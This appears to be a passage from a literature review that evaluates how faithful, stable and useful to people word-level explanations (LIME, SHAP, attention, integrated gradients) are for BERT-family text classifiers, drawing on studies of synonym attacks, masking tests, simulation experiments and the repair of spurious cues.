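On film reviews, LIME kept about 4.2 of its top five words when rerun on unchanged text and 3.6 after the attack, so deliberately searching for damaging synonyms removed about half a word more than LIME's own randomness did. DistilBERT and RoBERTa gave similar results. Most of the top words survived the attack, though the order within the top five changed more.

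Some of the change in the explanations may also be faithful. The attack preserves the predicted label, but BERT could reach that label by relying on different words after the edit. The edits were also detectable, since they roughly doubled the film reviews' perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text. Leave-one-out scores have no random component, so calculating them before and after each edit would show how far the classifier's own response had changed. Burger and colleagues do not settle what causes the instability.

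Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on SHAP in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*. They gave each word a 20% chance of being swapped for a synonym from a dictionary database. Their stability score for BERT on film-review sentences fell from 0.110 to 0.095, a statistically significant difference. RoBERTa's score fell from 0.200 to 0.179, and DistilBERT's from 0.006 to 0.005.

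These numbers are weaker evidence about rewording than they seem. The score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of different texts with the same label, so it doesn't compare a review with its own paraphrase. One review might be positive because of "wonderful" and another because of "moving", and faithful explanations of the two should differ. Sakib and colleagues also don't explain how they match scores between texts with different words. They ran the model only 100 times per explanation, which is few enough for SHAP's random variation to matter, given the differences Yang and colleagues had found between seeds. The result shows that synonyms changed something, but not how stable any single explanation was.

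### SHAP and attention on film reviews and hate speech

In July 2026, Firmawan and Darnoto compared SHAP with attention in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*. They fine-tuned four encoders (BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa) on long film reviews and on tweets labelled for hate speech. DeBERTa is a later relative of BERT that handles word content and position separately. To score tokens by attention, they averaged the weights from [CLS] in the last layer. They then masked the one, three or five highest-scoring tokens and measured the average change in the model's confidence. The table gives the results for five tokens.

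| Model | Film reviews, SHAP / attention | Hate speech, SHAP / attention |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.7% / 28.4% | 33.8% / 21.3% |
| RoBERTa | 47.1% / 31.7% | 37.4% / 23.5% |
| DistilBERT | 38.5% / 26.1% | 30.2% / 19.7% |
| DeBERTa | 49.3% / 33.2% | 39.8% / 25.1% |

SHAP beat attention in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and number of tokens. The test favored SHAP because both score words by masking them, but the gap is large and fits the earlier evidence against raw attention weights. Without a random baseline, it is unclear whether attention did better than chance.

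The other comparisons in the study are less well supported. Firmawan and Darnoto infer that explanations are most faithful for DeBERTa and least faithful for DistilBERT, but Crothers and colleagues warn against this kind of comparison between models. Firmawan and Darnoto also attribute the lower scores on tweets to slang and implicit meaning, but class balance could explain them equally well. Only 5.8% of the tweets were hate speech, and masking five words of a harmless tweet is unlikely to change a classifier's prediction.

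The paper also reports how consistent the explanations are between the two domains, using 50 neutral sentences. For BERT, the rank correlation is 0.61 for SHAP and 0.44 for attention. The paper says the correlation compares SHAP's ranking with attention's, but that would give one number per model, not two. Perhaps the figures compare the film-review version of each model with the hate-speech version. If so, a high correlation isn't obviously good, because two models trained for different tasks should often rely on different words.

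The absolute sizes of the changes in confidence are also puzzling. Sakib and colleagues also masked BERT's top five SHAP tokens in IMDb reviews, and its confidence fell by an average of 2.2 percentage points. Firmawan and Darnoto found a change of 42.7%. Their formula counts increases in confidence as well as decreases, and the two studies fine-tuned different models and calculated SHAP differently, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a roughly twentyfold gap. Until someone explains it, neither figure is a reliable measure of how much SHAP's top words matter to BERT.

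### Three encoders, one legal task

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) examines whether making a classifier fairer changes how faithful its explanations are. The main model was LegalBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on legal text. Given the text of a case from the European Court of Human Rights, it predicted which articles of the human rights convention the applicants had invoked.

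One study added a penalty during fine-tuning that pushed apart the vectors of opposites such as "honest" and "deceptive", to try to weaken stereotypes. The penalty didn't make the predictions measurably fairer, and it worsened SHAP's sufficiency, the change in the model's output when only the top-scored tokens remain. Sufficiency worsened with all five random seeds, and pairing the same words at random had much the same effect, so the decline wasn't caused by targeting stereotypes.

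| Share of tokens kept | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 |

El Kacemi and colleagues interpret this as a loss of faithfulness. But in a text of 512 tokens, the last row keeps about 51 tokens and the first row about 5. If SHAP had found the important ones, keeping ten times as many should have brought the output clearly closer to the original. Instead, it made almost no difference without the penalty and moved the output further away when the penalty was used. The results probably reflect how each model reacts to text that is mostly [MASK] tokens more than which words SHAP selected. SHAP also had to estimate up to 512 token scores from only 128 altered texts. Integrated gradients gave the same pattern, but the test masked the text in the same way, so this agreement doesn't show whether the explanations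 or the masking caused the pattern. El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have distorted their results.

They repeated the experiment on two general-purpose encoders, RoBERTa and BERT, with three seeds each and the same cases and penalty. At 5% of tokens, RoBERTa's sufficiency worsened from 0.116 to 0.159 on average, but only in two of the three seeds. BERT's average barely changed, rising by 0.0003, and one seed improved. On LegalBERT, the effect had looked completely reliable.

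### Which results carry over

The ranking of explanation methods doesn't carry over reliably from one study to another. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) compared six methods on five encoders, from the small TinyBERT to a large version of DeBERTa. LIME agreed best with human annotators in nine of ten combinations of model and dataset. The exception was BERT-base on tweets, where LIME still scored 0.47 against 0.10 for gradient times input. On the same collection of tweets, Atanasova and colleagues had found gradient times input slightly ahead of LIME, at 0.77 to 0.75.

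Both studies report mean average precision, but they calculate it differently and used different annotators. Mersha and colleagues give credit only when a word has the same rank in the explanation as in the annotators' list, which is much stricter than checking whether people marked the word at all. Agreement with people measures plausibility, and Mersha and colleagues didn't test faithfulness by removing words.

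It did measure consistency, and attention weights scored 0.9999 for every model on both datasets. This measure compares two models trained with different seeds and checks whether their explanations differ more on texts where their attention differs more. An explanation made of attention weights is therefore guaranteed a nearly perfect score, which does not show whether the classifier relied on the highlighted words.

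Raw attention does poorly in more than one study that tests explanations by removing words. It lost to SHAP on all four encoders in the 2026 comparison, and it did much worse than attention combined with gradients in the tests by Eggen and colleagues. Long texts also cause problems in more than one study. LIME and Shapley sampling did no better than random scores on the long film reviews used by Atanasova and colleagues. In Burger and colleagues' experiments, changing the number of samples altered LIME's explanations most on the longest texts.

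Developers can't tell in advance from these studies whether LIME, Shapley values or gradients are best for a particular BERT classifier. A developer could fine-tune a copy of the classifier with a planted shortcut and see which methods reveal it. The copy is a different model, so the result won't transfer perfectly, but it comes from the developer's own task and architecture, and the test usually takes only one extra round of fine-tuning.

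## Whether the explanations help people predict and correct the model

Even a faithful explanation may not help its reader. Someone could study the highlighted words in twenty reviews and still be unable to predict how the classifier will label the next one. Researchers check this with simulation tests, in which people study a model's predictions and then guess its output on new texts or edit a text to change the output.

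### Guessing the model's output

Simulation tests can easily give misleading results. LIME's scores often reveal the predicted label, so participants shouldn't see the explanation for a prediction they are trying to guess. Participants can also do well by guessing the correct label, because an accurate classifier usually predicts it. In a test in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants saw the explanations while they guessed, and the models classified 80% to 90% of the texts correctly. Anyone good at classifying the texts could have scored about that well without understanding the models.

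*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) avoided both problems. It tested 32 undergraduates on a bidirectional LSTM, not BERT, that classified sentences from film reviews. In one test, participants studied 16 sentences with the model's predictions and guessed its output for new ones, then studied the same 16 with explanations and guessed again. In another, they saw a sentence with its prediction and guessed the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The model misclassified about half of the original test sentences, so knowing the correct labels was little help.

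Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's output 62.7% of the time on text. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point and Anchors by 1.7, but both estimates had margins of error above 9 points, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. For a model of census data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points (p = 0.014).

One example shows why guessing was hard. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and participants had to guess its output for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The Anchors rule required the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME gave every word a weight below 0.04, which suggested that the edits hardly mattered, but the model's prediction changed to negative.

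### Editing hotel reviews

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of BERT in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* and let people experiment with the model. They recruited 173 people online to work with classifiers that distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are about 60% accurate at this task, compared with 87.8% for a linear model and 89.8% for BERT.

Participants were given 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training reviews. For each review, they guessed the classifier's label, then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the classifier's confidence and, if possible, change its label. They saw the new prediction after each edit. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they couldn't invent details that changed the experience described, such as unfriendly staff. On training reviews, highlights appeared after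 the guess and updated with each edit, while test reviews had no highlights.

Five groups of about 25 people worked with BERT. One saw no explanations, one saw LIME highlights and one saw highlights from integrated gradients. The other two saw highlights based on the word weights of a linear "student" model, which the researchers trained to imitate BERT's predictions on 13,700 more hotel reviews. The student agreed with BERT on 88.2% of those reviews. One of these two groups also saw a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each label.

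| Shown during training | Correct guesses | Labels changed, training | Labels changed, test | Fall in confidence, test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Student's weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Student's weights and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

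None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses, and neither LIME nor integrated gradients helped them edit the test reviews. The student's weights and word list together increased the share of labels changed in the test by an estimated 18.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 26.6). Arora and colleagues also describe the student's weights alone as helpful, but the evidence for this is weaker, with an estimated gain of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 15.4).

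The linear classifier gave a similar result. Showing people its true weights raised the share of labels they changed from 8.2% to 36.7% during training, but only from 15.0% to 16.0% in the test. People can therefore use the true weights while they can see them and still learn little they can apply later.

### Local highlights against a global word list

The test favoured global explanations because participants had to apply what they had learned to new reviews. With local highlights, they had to work out general patterns from 20 reviews. The word list gave them patterns drawn from thousands of BERT's predictions, including words they could add to a review. About 18% of the insertions in the test contained a listed word.

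The training results are more damaging for LIME, because people could see its highlights on the review they were editing and still changed no more labels than people without explanations. They weren't ignoring the highlights, because 67% of their first substitutions replaced a word in the top fifth of LIME's ranking. LIME may have ranked the words badly, or its estimates of the effect of removing a word may have been poor predictions of the effect of replacing it. Integrated gradients did help people during training, so a local explanation can be useful for the text it describes.

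Some of the difficulty may also come from how people read highlights. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) report in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that highlighting nearby words affects how important a word seems, and they cite earlier evidence that word length does too.

The experiment doesn't show that global explanations are always better. Arora and colleagues didn't test a word list made from local scores, such as the averaged SHAP values that *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP* (2025) uses to describe a classifier of students' conversations. They also didn't test the student model's word list on its own or with LIME's highlights.

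A linear student is also unusually well suited to hotel reviews, because a linear model detects fake ones almost as accurately as BERT. A fixed word list can't explain unusual predictions, and it would be less useful for a classifier that treats "good" differently after "not".

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) found a similar advantage for linear models with the same hotel-review data, but its 480 participants judged whether reviews were fake rather than predicting a model's output. Highlights from a linear model helped them more than LIME highlights for BERT, even though BERT was the more accurate classifier. LIME highlights helped more than highlights based on BERT's attention weights. But the attention highlights couldn't show which label a word supported, and in an earlier experiment by Lai and colleagues, highlights without that information made no significant difference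 even for a linear model.

### When the model gives wrong advice

People who use a classifier to make decisions need to know when to reject its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people do this, with 1,626 participants. For beer and book reviews, participants judged the sentiment with advice from a RoBERTa classifier and LIME explanations of that advice. For law school admission test questions, RoBERTa supplied the answers, but one of the researchers wrote the explanations, partly from a preparation book.

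The researchers chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people, so following all its advice was not the best strategy. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw LIME highlights for the predicted label were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing only the prediction and confidence on any of the three tasks.

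For beer reviews and law questions, explanations of the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage people to accept advice whether or not it is correct. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. The researchers suggest that the model's mistakes on books were easy to spot, so people may have learned to rely on it less.

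They also tried showing evidence for both labels whenever the model was less confident. People then agreed less often with its uncertain advice, but their final accuracy didn't significantly improve. Accuracy also didn't significantly improve when phrases that one of the researchers chose replaced LIME's highlights. In a sample of written comments, only about 5% of the people who had seen explanations said they used them to check the model's reasoning.

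### Ratings and simulated participants

Asking people to rate explanations is easier than running a simulation test, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher-rated explanations helped people guess the model's output better. *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a university thesis on hate-speech detection, reports that participants' trust ratings for explanations of wrong classifications were 96% to 98% as high as for correct ones. Participants also couldn't reliably distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

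Studies from 2026 still use ratings. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare two kinds of explanation for a fake-review detector. Participants found explanations written by a language model easier to understand and more persuasive than word highlights from relevance propagation. The researchers had interviewed people about how they recognise fake reviews, then instructed the language model to refer to the cues those people described. The high ratings may therefore show only that the explanations were plausible.

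In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) replaced the participants with language models, which predicted the outputs of several classifiers, including a RoBERTa-base emotion classifier. LIME explanations improved their predictions only slightly. But on several datasets, the language models matched more than 70% of a classifier's outputs from the class names and a task description alone.

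Half of the classifiers' outputs in this test were wrong, so always giving the correct label would match only 50% of them. Matching 70% requires agreeing with at least 40% of the classifiers' errors. Poché and colleagues suspect that the language models mostly solved the task themselves and made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers. Also, when the class names were replaced with codes, an "explanation" that only named the predicted class beat every concept-based method they tested, because it revealed what the codes meant. LIME's small benefit here is therefore weak evidence about how much it would help people.

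*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also uses a language model as the predictor. Among explanations based on importance scores, those that pointed to whole sentences helped most. Rewriting the evidence more fluently helped very little. This fits the idea that an explanation's content matters more than its style, but the result needs testing with people.

### Finding and fixing spurious cues

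Word scores have helped developers repair BERT classifiers. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) studied BERT models that often labelled harmless texts as hate speech because the texts mentioned a group. They scored each word by replacing it with padding while a language model varied the nearby words. When they averaged the scores over many posts, "muslim", "jews" and "mexican" were among the 20 words that counted most towards a hate speech label.

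They then fine-tuned new classifiers with a penalty on the scores of 25 group names:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, *S* is the list of names, $\phi(w)$ is a word's score and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. They measured false alarms on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mentioned the groups, assuming that none of the articles contained hate speech.

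| Classifier | F1 score on social media posts | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9% | 77.8% |
| Group names deleted from all texts | 63.4% | 89.8% |
| Weak penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 69.5% | 83.2% |
| Strong penalty ($\alpha = 1$) | 66.7% | 90.1% |

The strong penalty cut false alarms on news articles from about 22% to 10%, and the F1 score fell by less than it typically varied between training runs. The result on news articles matters because the training directly lowers the explanation scores, so lower explanation scores alone wouldn't prove that the classifier had improved.

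This is a good example of repairing a known problem, but not of discovering a new one. Earlier researchers had already reported that such classifiers give too much weight to group names, and Kennedy and colleagues took their 25 names from the top features of a linear model.

Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, found cues they believed nobody had reported. They combined integrated-gradients scores from tweets whose toxicity a BERT classifier had misjudged. The top tokens included "you", "@" and several punctuation marks. Masking "you" changed the prediction for 13.6% of the tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for a random token.

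They also tested whether other people could find such cues. Nine graduate students examined film reviews that a BERT classifier had misclassified because of planted words, such as particular adjectives or first names. The students could also try their own texts on the classifier. They identified 31.6% of the planted cues with integrated gradients, 47.0% with a method that highlights words in the training examples that most influenced a prediction, and only 3.7% when shown those training examples without highlights.

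These percentages are rough because there were only nine students. Still, those using integrated gradients missed about two thirds of the cues, even though the planted words almost determined the training labels and the students knew there was something to find. A developer who doesn't suspect a problem would probably do worse. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) also argues that finding an unknown cue is harder than confirming a suspected one.

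Tools such as *XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) let users give feedback on explanations and then update the model, but users still have to recognise the problem. Some cues are also hard to see in highlights. For example, a classifier may decide that one sentence implies another because they share many words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that when every word in the second sentence also appears in the first, even correct highlights may not reveal that the classifier is relying on the overlap.
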